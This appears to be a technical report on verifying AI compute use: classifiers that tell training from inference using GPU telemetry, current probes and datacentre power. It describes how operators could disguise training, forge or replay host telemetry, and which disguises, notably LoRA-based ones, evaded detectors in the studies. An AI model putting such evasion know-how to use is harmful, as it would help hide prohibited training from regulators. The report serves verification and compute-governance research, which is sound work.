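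These readings describe the chip's physical state, not the data on it. A reading of 60 GB of memory in use could come from a language model or a weather simulation. The readings would still reveal some information about a customer, for example the rough size of its workload and the hours when it was busy. Taking them does not measurably slow the GPU, whereas a detailed profiling method that the researchers cite adds 1,200–5,300% to running time.

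The readings from each window of 5 to 60 seconds are summarised as 166 numbers, called features. Thirteen statistics for each of the nine readings, such as the average and the spread, make up 117 of them. Another 15 compare power, utilisation and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. If a job's power rises and falls every five seconds, the five-second comparison shows a close match even if the average power is unremarkable. The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilisation, the rate at which memory fills up and the share of time the GPU is idle.

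### How training differs physically from inference

Training repeats one cycle thousands of times: a forward pass, a backward pass, an exchange of results between GPUs and an update of the weights. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) sampled power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven stretch, because a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward and two going back. Power dropped to a plateau whenever the software saved a checkpoint.

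Serving a language model produces a different power pattern from training one. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the reply one token at a time (decode). *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a paper on planning data-centre power, reports that prefill draws 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decode draws 40–60%, though a busy server usually does both at once for different customers. Wang and colleagues found repeated power swings during steady serving, but not the large, regular drops that checkpoints cause in training.

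Training and inference also differ in memory use. Full training stores gradients and optimiser state alongside the weights. Inference needs neither, but it keeps a cache of the conversation that grows with every token. Serving software often reserves space for this cache in advance, which keeps the memory reading flat.

Readings taken once a second can distinguish individual training steps only if the steps are long enough. Llama 3 405B took about 6.2 seconds per training step, so a 30-second window would contain nearly five steps, with about six readings in each. A small model can complete several steps in a second, which is too fast for these readings to separate them.

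GPUs that train together have to synchronise at every step, which creates traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. None of the classifier's nine readings measures this traffic. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise it, but it can only have done so indirectly, for instance from brief dips in power while GPUs waited for one another.

A simple threshold on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would not separate training from other work. In tests on an H100, 101 of 286 configurations that did no training had ratios within the range for training. Large batches of images and long prompts were among the causes.

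They regard energy as the hardest thing for an evader to hide, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same tokens. That difference would help a verifier that had a trustworthy count of tokens, but NVML does not provide one. Wang and colleagues found that once a GPU nears its power limit, extra work makes the job take longer and barely raises the power. Two GPUs at that limit could therefore draw the same number of watts while one trained a model and the other served one. Without a token count, the verifier has to rely mostly on how the readings change over time.

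### The dataset and the classifier

The dataset has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models from four chip generations, ranging from a laptop GPU to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip:

| Type of run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 |
| Training disguised as other work | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Non-AI work and idle GPUs | 185 |

The non-AI work included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The runs took about 65 hours of wall-clock time in total, averaging less than three minutes each, whereas real training runs can last for months. Some of the features describe how memory fills during the first 30 seconds, so a verifier who started monitoring partway through a run would miss them.

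The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and the trees' combined results give a probability that the GPU was training. A simpler model that only added up weighted features reached 89.8% accuracy, about eight percentage points below the random forest, so combinations of features evidently matter.

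For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision into two steps. One forest uses all the features to decide whether the workload is AI. If it is, a second forest classifies it as training or inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so the result doesn't depend on a particular chip's typical wattage, which an evader could imitate.

They tested the classifier by dividing the runs into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every group had served as the test. All the windows from one run had to stay in the same group because consecutive windows overlapped by half, so a classifier trained on one could very easily classify the next. However, they assigned runs to groups at random, so the classifier could have been trained on one run of a program and tested on another run of the same program.

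### What the accuracy figures measure

Rahman and Tajdari's headline figure of 98.2% is the share of 30-second windows that the classifier correctly labelled as training or not training, out of 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. They present it as a result for undisguised work, but only 983 of the runs were undisguised, so it must also include disguised training. In this test, the classifier had usually seen other examples of the same disguises.

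The classifier missed 1.1% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of all others. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 88 of the 2,880 windows from a GPU that served customers all day. Shorter windows worked almost as well, with 98.15% accuracy at five seconds.

The researchers also report 100% accuracy on undisguised runs when the classifier was trained on data from all nine GPU models. This is hard to reconcile with the false positives, since all the inference and non-AI runs were undisguised. Perhaps the 100% was calculated over whole runs and the 3.06% over windows. In a harder test, they withheld every run of one undisguised workload at a time from training, and accuracy averaged 97.6%.

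The classifier did very well on unfamiliar hardware. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, it scored 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. The training GPUs had probably run many of the same programs as the test GPU, so this tested the classifier on new hardware running familiar work. A classifier trained on just one GPU model was less reliable. Its score stayed above 90% when the training and test GPUs were both data-centre chips, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a gaming or laptop GPU and tested on a data-centre chip.

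### Five rounds of evasion

The researchers played both sides of a contest. In each of five rounds, they devised new ways to make training look like other work, measured how often the existing classifier caught them, then retrained it. They produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would handle a disguise it had never seen, they withheld one family at a time from its training data:

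| Round | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after learning that disguise | Caught after learning only other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader had studied the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Each of these figures is the share of disguised training that the classifier caught. They don't count false alarms, so a program that labelled everything as training would score 100%. They are therefore not comparable with the 98.2%, which reflects both missed training and false alarms.

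The 43–87% in the last row is also the range Rahman and Tajdari give in their abstract for the hardest cases. The low end is the average over three variants of one round 5 family (42.6%), and the high end is the average over eight variants of the other (87.4%), so individual variants could fall outside the range. The average over all 20 families was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the two in round 5. Each family counted equally in these averages, whether it had one variant or eleven.

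The evader in round 5 had a copy of the classifier from round 4, which the researchers compare to a developer stealing it from the regulator. But an evader could also do well while knowing nothing about the classifier. One family from such an evader, in round 1, had a detection rate of just 59.1% when the classifier had not been trained on it.

The last column may also overstate how well the classifier would detect new disguises. In round 3, the previous classifier caught only about half of the disguised training. After retraining on other disguises, including some from the same round, it caught at least 87% of each family left out of the retraining. But the same two people invented all of those disguises. A real evader might invent a less similar one, and the regulator's initial detection rate would then be closer to those in the first column.

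The tests on several GPUs are the most relevant to large training runs, and in those tests the classifier caught 99.6–100% of unfamiliar disguises. But none of the machines had more than eight GPUs, and the evaders used only standard training software. The researchers argue that disguises would waste too much computing to be practical for the largest models, but they leave measuring that waste to future work, so this remains a plausible guess.

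### Reinforcement learning and other mixed work

None of the 867 training runs in the dataset is listed as reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of building models that reason or use tools, and much of it looks like inference.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating attempts took 49% of the time in each training step for ordinary replies and 58% for long chains of reasoning. It cites earlier measurements of over 90% for long outputs. Generation uses the same software that companies use to serve customers and has the same bottleneck, the speed at which the GPU can read its memory (*SortedRL*, 2026).

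In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a typical training step for the smaller model took 462 seconds, of which generation took 373. That is about twelve 30-second windows of generation followed by three of other work. A classifier that labelled every window correctly would therefore label four-fifths of this training run as inference. For the larger model, generation took almost 87% of the step.

A classifier could look for a regular cycle of several minutes of apparent inference followed by a short burst of training. This would be better than treating a job as training if any of its windows looks like training, because with a false-positive rate of 3% per window, nearly every long inference job would eventually be misclassified.

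Even that would fail on systems that generate attempts and update the weights on separate GPUs at the same time, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. The GPUs that generate attempts never run a backward pass. Labeling each of them "inference" would be accurate but would miss that they were part of a training run, so a verifier would have to look at the whole group. As Gholipour and colleagues explain, the generating GPUs receive new weights after each update, and in many systems those that finish early wait for the slowest attempt. Ordinary serving doesn't require this pattern, but nobody appears to have tested whether NVML readings reveal it.

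Some fine-tuning is also hard to recognise. LoRA, a common method, updates only a small set of added weights, which leaves a weaker trace than updating the whole model. The family with the 42.6% detection rate was based on LoRA.

False alarms could be more common on real inference than in the tests. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their dataset has no inference serving many users at once, which is how companies normally run language models. *Governing Through the Cloud* raised a similar concern about earlier classifiers, which reached about 95% accuracy mostly on workloads the researchers had run themselves. Real customers' software varies more, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

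### Who can alter the readings

A cloud provider is well placed to use this method because it controls the host, the computer that contains the GPUs, while the customer controls only its own programs. A dishonest customer can change how its programs behave but can't tamper with the provider's readings. The provider loses this advantage if it rents out whole machines and gives the customer control of the operating system.

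When an outside verifier checks a cluster's owner, the owner controls the host and could send last week's readings from an honest inference job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an H100 has no sealed usage log, and that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. All the detection rates above depend on nobody tampering with the telemetry in these ways.

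Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a verifier would need. The GPU would have to supply its readings by a route the owner cannot tamper with. It would also have to sign them with a key built into the hardware, in a way that prevents anyone from resending old readings. Finally, the monitoring computer would have to prove that it was running the agreed classifier rather than one that labeled every workload as inference.

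Nvidia does not sell a complete system of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence service has some of the parts, but it is voluntary and customers install it themselves. A program on the host collects the GPU's readings and sends them to Nvidia. The GPU also produces signed evidence that its firmware and configuration are genuine, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the H100. Nvidia does not describe a similar signature for the readings, so the host's operating system could report false power and utilisation even when the GPU's firmware is genuine.

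A second measurement can expose some disguised workloads. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from a wall-plug meter. During undisguised AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. Under some of the disguises it used 180–230 watts because they kept the main processor busy, and NVML's readings did not show this increase. A verifier could also use its own current probe, as in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

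Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted readings. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle at an unpredictable moment, such as multiplying two large random matrices, then checks and times the answer. The answer takes longer if the GPU is busy with something else. A similar memory test shows whether data is on the GPU or in slower memory elsewhere. They present these tests as rough indicators, not proofs. The puzzles also use power and computing time, and a slow answer shows that a GPU was busy but not whether it was training.

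### Comparing the prediction with the job record

*Governing Through the Cloud* outlines how a cloud provider could apply a classifier only to customers whose machines were powerful enough to train an advanced model. The provider would ask these customers what they planned to run, check their answers against the classifier's predictions, and look more closely where the predictions were uncertain. Baker and colleagues describe a stricter version for future chips with secure hardware. When loading each workload, the operator would declare it as training or inference and state where in memory the weights and data would be.

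Suppose a job record lists ten hours of inference on eight GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. That makes 9,600 half-minute windows, and at the measured false-positive rate the classifier would flag about 290 of them as training even if the record were true. False positives could therefore explain nearly all of 300 flagged windows scattered over the ten hours. But suppose the classifier flags 2,000 windows, and 1,800 of them fall between 02:00 and 04:00. That is almost every window on all eight GPUs in those two hours, so an investigator could reclassify those 16 GPU-hours as unattributed until someone accounted for them.

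Several mismatches have common innocent explanations, which an investigator should check first:

| Job record | Predicted type | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Training | Very long prompts, large batches, or fine-tuning with the wrong label |
| Training | Inference | Reinforcement learning, tests of a checkpoint, or generation of training data |
| Non-AI work | Training | Scientific software that the classifier has never seen |
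| No record | Training | Hardware tests, or a job whose record is missing |

The provider also has to choose how confident the classifier must be before it flags a window. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a cloud company would probably want fewer, because each one could mean questioning a legitimate customer.

This comparison could catch the clerk in the earlier example who recorded training as customer service, but not the team that used approved training hours for a second model, because the classifier and the record would both label that work as training.

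## Checking declared work against GPU current

A verifier could measure a GPU's current directly by clamping its own probe around the GPU's power cable. These readings would be harder to forge than telemetry from the cluster's host computers, which an operator that controls those computers can falsify. The probe's signal never passes through the operator's chips or software, so the operator could change it only by tampering with the equipment or by changing what the GPU does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on secure monitoring devices for AI chips, makes a similar point about power readings in general. It adds that several independent readings would be harder to falsify than one, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

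Two experiments in 2026 used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the current inside. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure the GPU's total power use. But it can follow changes that last a tiny fraction of a second, which telemetry read once a second would miss.

Total power would be a poor guide to hidden work anyway, because the same energy can support very different amounts of computation. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter shows. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. From measurements on A100s, they put the upper limit at 116% of what the GPU could have done at peak speed in the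 declared number format. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. They also found a way to schedule work that would hide at least 41%.

The limit fell to 5.9% under the assumption that the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions. If that result carried over to 100,000 H100s, it would still leave room for about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations a year, or 18 times the 10²⁵ FLOP limit used in the earlier examples. The pattern of the current over time may be more useful than the total.

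### Recognising training or recognising declared work

One way to interpret the pattern in GPU current is to train a classifier on labelled examples of AI training and other work, as Rahman and Tajdari did with telemetry. The classifier may be less accurate when the operator's chips, software or disguises differ from those in the examples.

Scher and Thiergart proposed a signature check that needs examples of declared work only. Inspectors would have temporary access to the operator's code to confirm what a GPU was running while they recorded its signals. Afterwards they would need only the signals. Any clear departure from the recordings would raise an alarm, whether or not the GPU was training. To avoid detection, hidden training would have to resemble a particular declared workload, which is probably harder than looking unlike training.

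Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead record the signatures on similar hardware under its own control. The operator would not have to give inspectors access to its machines for the recordings, but signatures recorded on one set of chips would have to be valid for another.

### A classifier trained on current

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp, tested a classifier on one Nvidia H200. They clamped the coil around the GPU's auxiliary power cable and took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

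The researchers made 680 recordings of 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three types of training, and they recorded each combination ten times, reloading the model each time. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, and included an idle GPU.

Their software reduced each recording to 30 features. Most describe how much of the signal's variation is fast and how much is slow, and the others describe how the signal changes over time, such as how regularly it repeats. None depends on the absolute size of the signal. A two-step random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's then labelled each recording as training, inference or non-AI work.

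The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings from models it had not trained on. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%. But Gargiulo and Kulp held out individual models, not whole families. Their set includes three sizes of Qwen3, so the classifier could have learned from two of them before being tested on the third.

A larger gap in the test is that its inference recordings covered only prompt processing and never a model generating a reply token by token, which takes up much of a real server's time. The 97% result is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would mistake customers' ordinary inference for training.

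The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step. The GPU spends most of an update moving data, so the current is quieter than during the forward and backward passes and has a different mix of frequencies. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy was still about 95%, so a verifier could probably use a slower and cheaper instrument.

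Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, as a dishonest operator might, and made another 680 recordings. In the examples they list, the disguises slowed training by 28–69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48–88% under the fourth, which was based on LoRA.

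That range is a 95% confidence interval that reflects differences among the 17 models, so it is not directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's 43–87%. Their hardest disguise was also based on LoRA.

The fourth disguise was hard to catch because its weight updates were brief and barely affected features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a second test that looks for a single short dip in the current with the frequencies typical of an update. If it finds one, it changes the label from inference to training. This raised detection to 98–100%.

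The two tests would probably handle a new disguise less well than this improvement suggests, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the second test after studying the disguise that had defeated the first. They also set the second test's sensitivity so that it raised no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the sensitivity using some recordings and ran the test on others, it did raise some extra false alarms.

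### A signature check on one GPU

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a signature check, also on a single H200. He recorded 23.4 hours of current in total, using a language model with 168 million parameters for the AI work. The declared work was processing prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. He also recorded undisguised training, five kinds of disguised training and non-AI computing.

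His software divides the current into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is. Each of the forest's 500 trees splits the windows at a random value of a random feature, then keeps splitting the resulting groups the same way. An unusual window tends to end up alone after a few splits, as a very tall person would if someone kept dividing a crowd at random heights. Windows that need fewer splits on average get higher scores.

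Kimpson built the forest from 680 windows of declared work, so a high score means the GPU is doing something unlike that work. To set the threshold, he used 340 more windows from a different day, half token generation and half idle. He chose 0.629, the score that 95% of these windows fell below. The software flags any window that scores higher.

An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged, and it ends after five in a row are unflagged. In continuous monitoring, a new five-second window begins every second, so the alarm can start soon after the work changes.

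On the day of the main test, Kimpson hid 192 bursts of training within declared inference. They lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Four were cut short by the end of a recording, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds.

In 47 of the 188 cases, an alarm was already on when the burst began, so the median delay is calculated from the other 141. Kimpson counted the 47 as detections because, in those recordings, the software had flagged at most a fifth of the windows between bursts, a limit that excludes alarms that were on almost constantly.

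The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The rest was about 28 minutes of token generation, and the day included no declared prompt processing. The low number of alarms is therefore mainly evidence of how the monitor behaves when GPUs are idle.

All the hidden bursts used one kind of disguise. In separate tests on individual windows, the check detected at least 99.9% of training hidden by each of the five kinds of disguise, but Kimpson ran these tests on data he had used while developing the method. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this detector, and none was the LoRA-based kind that had caused problems in both earlier studies.

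The monitor still detected all 188 bursts with thresholds designed to flag anywhere from 1% to 10% of declared windows, and it also did so with stricter and looser alarm rules. But the margin was narrow for one disguised run. Its lowest score was 0.658, while resampling the threshold recordings gave thresholds as high as 0.641.

Kimpson also trained a classifier on the same GPU, using examples of declared work, open training and other disguises. It too detected all 188 bursts. It raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of token generation and none while the GPU was idle. These counts are too small to rank the two methods.

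Classifiers trained on other recordings did much worse. Kimpson tried two versions trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's data. The version whose training included their disguised runs caught his hardest disguised run but labelled all of his declared prompt processing as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed the disguised run entirely. Differences in equipment may explain some of this, but a verifier should still test a classifier on the operator's declared work before relying on it.

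### Loud and silent failures

A signature check depends on its reference, the recordings used to build the forest and set the threshold. Inspectors could leave a declared workload out of it by mistake. Kimpson calls the resulting failure loud if the check raises alarms on declared work, since the verifier can see that something is wrong, and silent if the check misses hidden training without raising such alarms.

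He tested several incomplete references:

| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden bursts of training | Response to declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, prompts and idle | Generation and idle | All 188 detected | One alarm, while idle | None |
| Generation and idle | Generation and idle | Not tested | Every prompt window flagged | Loud |
| Generation | Generation | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
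| Generation | Generation and idle | All 188 missed | No alarms | Silent |

In the third case, the check had no data from idle GPUs and treated idleness as undeclared work. It raised only four alarms in 8.35 hours of idle time because each one continued almost without a break. A verifier that counted only new alarms might think the monitor was working reasonably well, so it should also track how long alarms last.

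The last case differs from the third only in that the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time. Half of the windows in those recordings were idle, and they still scored high because the forest had been built without idle windows. The threshold had to rise to 0.786 to keep 95% of the windows below it. Hidden training scored lower than that, so it went unnoticed.

The higher threshold also hid the omission of prompt processing from both parts of the reference. This omission should have caused alarms, but prompt processing now scored below the threshold too. The verifier would have seen fewer alarms than with the complete reference and might have concluded that the check had improved.

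A positive control can expose this kind of failure. The verifier gives the monitor a recording of known training and checks whether it gets flagged. In this test, Kimpson's check flagged 100% of the windows with the complete reference, while the silent check flagged 0.17%.

If the reference recordings include prohibited work, the check can also miss such work later, without raising alarms on declared work. For example, if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording, the check could treat training as normal. Inspectors therefore need to be confident about what the GPU is running during the recordings. Scher and Thiergart propose temporary code access for this purpose.

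A positive control may not reveal such tampering. In one of Kimpson's tests, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed a disguised run completely. Ordinary training looked so different from the declared work that even a weakened check could detect it. A useful set of controls would include training that resembles the declared work as closely as a real disguise might, although the verifier cannot anticipate every disguise.

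### Keeping the reference up to date

Signals can change from day to day even when the workload does not. In an exploratory test, Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of token generation on a single day. These flagged an average of 29% of windows from other days and 11% from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only five of 850 token-generation windows.

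All five flagged windows were the first window of a run. If this holds on other machines, the number of flagged windows may depend more on how often jobs start than on how long they run. A verifier could ignore the first few seconds after each declared start, but would then have no evidence about what the GPU did in those seconds.

The check was less consistent on idle recordings, flagging 9% of the idle windows used to set the threshold but only 0.1% of those from the previous day. The equipment may have been partly responsible. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to stop very fast changes in current from appearing as slower ones, and he calculates that this distortion could have outweighed the real signal when the GPU was idle. Because the idle recordings helped set the threshold, other equipment might give a different threshold and a different number of alarms.

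An operator serving many models would need to declare and record each one, and record them again after any major software change. One isolation forest could accept several workloads, as Kimpson's did, so the verifier might not need a separate detector for each. Nobody has shown how well this works with hundreds of workloads. As the range of declared work grows, hidden training could be more likely to resemble some part of it.

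### Alarms across 100,000 GPUs

One alarm in 8.8 hours would be manageable on one GPU. If the same rate applied to each of 100,000 GPUs, and the verifier treated every alarm separately, the total would be:

100,000 GPUs ÷ 8.8 GPU-hours per alarm ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, 1,900 investigators would have to be working at any given time, day and night.

A rate based on one alarm is extremely uncertain. If false alarms occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one per 350 GPU-hours to one per 1.6 GPU-hours, or about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The rate is even less certain for GPUs that are generating tokens. Kimpson saw no alarms in 28 minutes of that work, but his upper bound is 6.3 per GPU-hour, which would be 630,000 an hour across the cluster.

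The three-out-of-five rule also protects less against false alarms than it seems to, because successive windows share four of their five seconds and one brief disturbance can cause several flags. The check flagged about 0.1% of idle windows on the test day. If flags occurred independently, three in five windows would be flagged by chance only once in thousands of hours, but an alarm occurred within 8.35 hours.

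The 100,000 GPUs supply 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. If the verifier could handle ten false alarms a day, the rate would have to fall to one false alarm per 240,000 GPU-hours, about 27,000 times lower than in the experiment. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor met this standard, researchers would need roughly 720,000 GPU-hours of declared work with no false alarms. They could collect this from 1,000 GPUs in 30 days.

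Pooling evidence from many chips would make detection easier, because a large training run uses thousands of GPUs at once. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm, which lasted less than 0.05% of the idle time, or at most about 15 seconds. At that rate, a group of 1,000 GPUs would average fewer than one false alarm at any moment. If false alarms on different GPUs were independent, 20 at once would almost never happen. A training run on the whole group would probably set off alarms on nearly all 1,000 GPUs.

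But false alarms on different GPUs may well be related. A software update, a temperature change or a disturbance in the power supply could change the current on every GPU in the group at once. Pooling would at least let the verifier treat these alarms as one incident. The verifier could then compare their timing with the operator's maintenance records and would need one explanation instead of 1,000.

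Waiting for 20 alarms would also mean ignoring training on fewer than 20 GPUs. If the verifier applied that rule to each of 100 groups, almost 2% of the cluster could run undeclared work without triggering an investigation. In a year, those GPUs could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming H100s at 40% MFU, although GPUs spread over 100 groups would be hard to use for one large run. The verifier would have to include this allowance in its unverified remainder.

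Combining evidence over time could also help distinguish a 15-second false alarm from a large training run, which might continue for a week. In simulations of whole-building power, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a day of observations still exposed at least 87% of such runs.

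Nobody has yet tested pooling with current probes on real clusters. Fitting the probes could be a major project, since Baker and colleagues think measuring individual chips precisely might require changing the design of servers. Using one probe for several GPUs would be cheaper, but it would measure their combined current, and Kimpson did not test whether the check would still work.

### Adding the results to the accounts

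With a signature check, the verifier could count only the chip-hours whose physical readings match a verified workload, an option Baker and colleagues describe. But they warn that an operator might find a way to do the declared work faster while keeping the same signal. The hours would then appear to match even though the GPU had spent part of them on something else.

Hours with an unexplained alarm would stay in the unverified remainder, but the alarm would not establish that anyone had trained a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its weight updates and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

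The check is best suited to GPUs that should not be doing any training. If an agreement allowed some training, inspectors would have to include it in the reference, and the check might then accept other training that looked similar. When Kimpson added full fine-tuning to the recordings used to build the forest, the check stopped flagging a separate fine-tuning run. An operator might therefore be able to use approved training hours to train a second model of the same design without being flagged.

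## Detecting training in a data centre's power draw

One meter on a building's power supply can monitor thousands of GPUs, so a verifier would not need a probe on every GPU's cable. But the meter measures only the combined power draw of the building's machines and cooling, so the verifier would have to find signs of training in that total.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues test a way to detect training from the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of GPUs go through training steps together. All their detection results come from simulated power data, and they had no measurements from a data centre. They used one real GPU, an A100, only for side experiments such as measuring how much disguising training slows it down.

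### The two hypotheses

The detector has to choose between two hypotheses about a facility that has declared inference as its main work:

- H₀: the facility is running the inference it declared.
- H₁: a large training run has replaced that inference.

Under both hypotheses, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share another 10% of the AI workloads' peak power, so the facility is doing some training even under H₀. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each small training run would use about 1.25% of the GPUs, assuming that GPUs are divided in the same proportions as power. At 40% MFU, that is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is above the 10²⁵ limit in the earlier examples. The method tests for one dominant run, so a facility could pass while breaking a strict limit with a smaller one.

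### How training steps produce a spectral line

The simulation divides a facility's power into a fixed part and a changing part:

P_fac(t) = P₀ + P_AI(t)

Here P_fac(t) is the facility's total power at time t, P₀ is the fixed overhead and P_AI(t) is the power of the AI workloads. The simulated overhead is 250 watts and the AI load peaks at 850 watts, about the scale of one accelerator board. The scale has little effect on the results, because detection depends mainly on the size of the training rhythm relative to other fluctuations.

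The training model comes from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who were studying how AI data centres could disturb power grids. In each training step, the GPUs compute at close to full power for 55–80% of the time. Power then falls by about 30% while they exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the speed of the steps:

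T_i = 1 ÷ [f₀ × g_i × (1 + ξ_i)]

T_i is the duration of step i in seconds, and f₀ is the run's usual number of steps per second, between 0.5 and 1.5. The factor g_i stays near 1 and changes slowly, as the speed of a real run does when a GPU overheats or a network link becomes congested. The random term ξ_i makes individual steps about 10% longer or shorter.

If every training step took exactly one second, the power would rise and fall once a second, a frequency of 1 hertz (Hz). A spectrum, which shows how much a signal varies at each frequency, would have a narrow spike, called a spectral line, at 1 Hz. Small differences in step duration widen the line, and slow drift in the duration moves it.

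Inference has no such shared rhythm. Ko and Zhu left it out of their model because they considered it intermittent and small, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own:

P_inf(t) ÷ P_peak = B + A × [1 + m × u(t)] × b(t) + Σ a × s(t − τ_k)

P_inf(t) is the power used for inference and P_peak is the peak power. B is the average power used to generate tokens, set at half the peak. The middle term describes fluctuations around that average. In it, b(t) is random noise spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and A is the size of that noise (0.40). u(t) is a slow random change in the mix of requests, and m is the strength of that change (0.4). The last term adds a short pulse s of height a (0.15) for each prompt, which arrives at a random time τ_k.

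Fluctuations in power from independent requests partly cancel out. Suppose 100 groups of GPUs each fluctuate by 10 kilowatts. Their total fluctuates by 1,000 kilowatts if they rise and fall together, as in training, but typically by only about 100 kilowatts if they fluctuate independently. Kimpson and colleagues modelled inference as a single group, which probably makes it noisier than a large service would be and training harder to detect. But the false-alarm rates depend on this model, which they have not checked against measured inference power.

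### Following a rhythm that drifts

The simulated meter records:

P_meter[n] = (h ∗ P_fac)(t_n) + η[n]

P_meter[n] is the meter's nth reading, taken at time t_n. The function h describes how the power equipment and the meter smooth the signal, ∗ means applying that smoothing, and η[n] is noise. The standard test has no smoothing, 20 readings a second, and noise with a standard deviation of 4 watts, about 0.5% of the average reading.

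A test that looks for a line at one fixed frequency fails when the line moves. The researchers instead used the Viterbi algorithm, an efficient way to find the best path through a series of possible states. Their software divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and compares each frequency with the frame's median:

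L(k, j) = ln[S(k, j) ÷ median of S in frame j]

S(k, j) is the strength of the variation at frequency k in frame j, and ln is the natural logarithm. The software then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1 ÷ N) × max[Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}|]

N is the number of frames and k_j is the path's frequency in frame j. The penalty λ, set at 1, lowers the score each time the path moves to a neighbouring frequency. A path can follow a strong line as it drifts, but jumping between random peaks adds little to its score. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

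### Detection rates and observation time

The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of simulated inference recordings would exceed it. These are the detection rates for a training run that nobody had disguised:

| Simulated condition | Five-minute recordings detected |
|---|---|
| Steady rhythm, standard meter | 100% |
| Very large drift in rhythm | 96% |
| Each reading averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
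| One reading per second | 33% |
| Each reading averaged over one second | 32% |

A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% with a moderate drift, at which the Viterbi detector still found every run.

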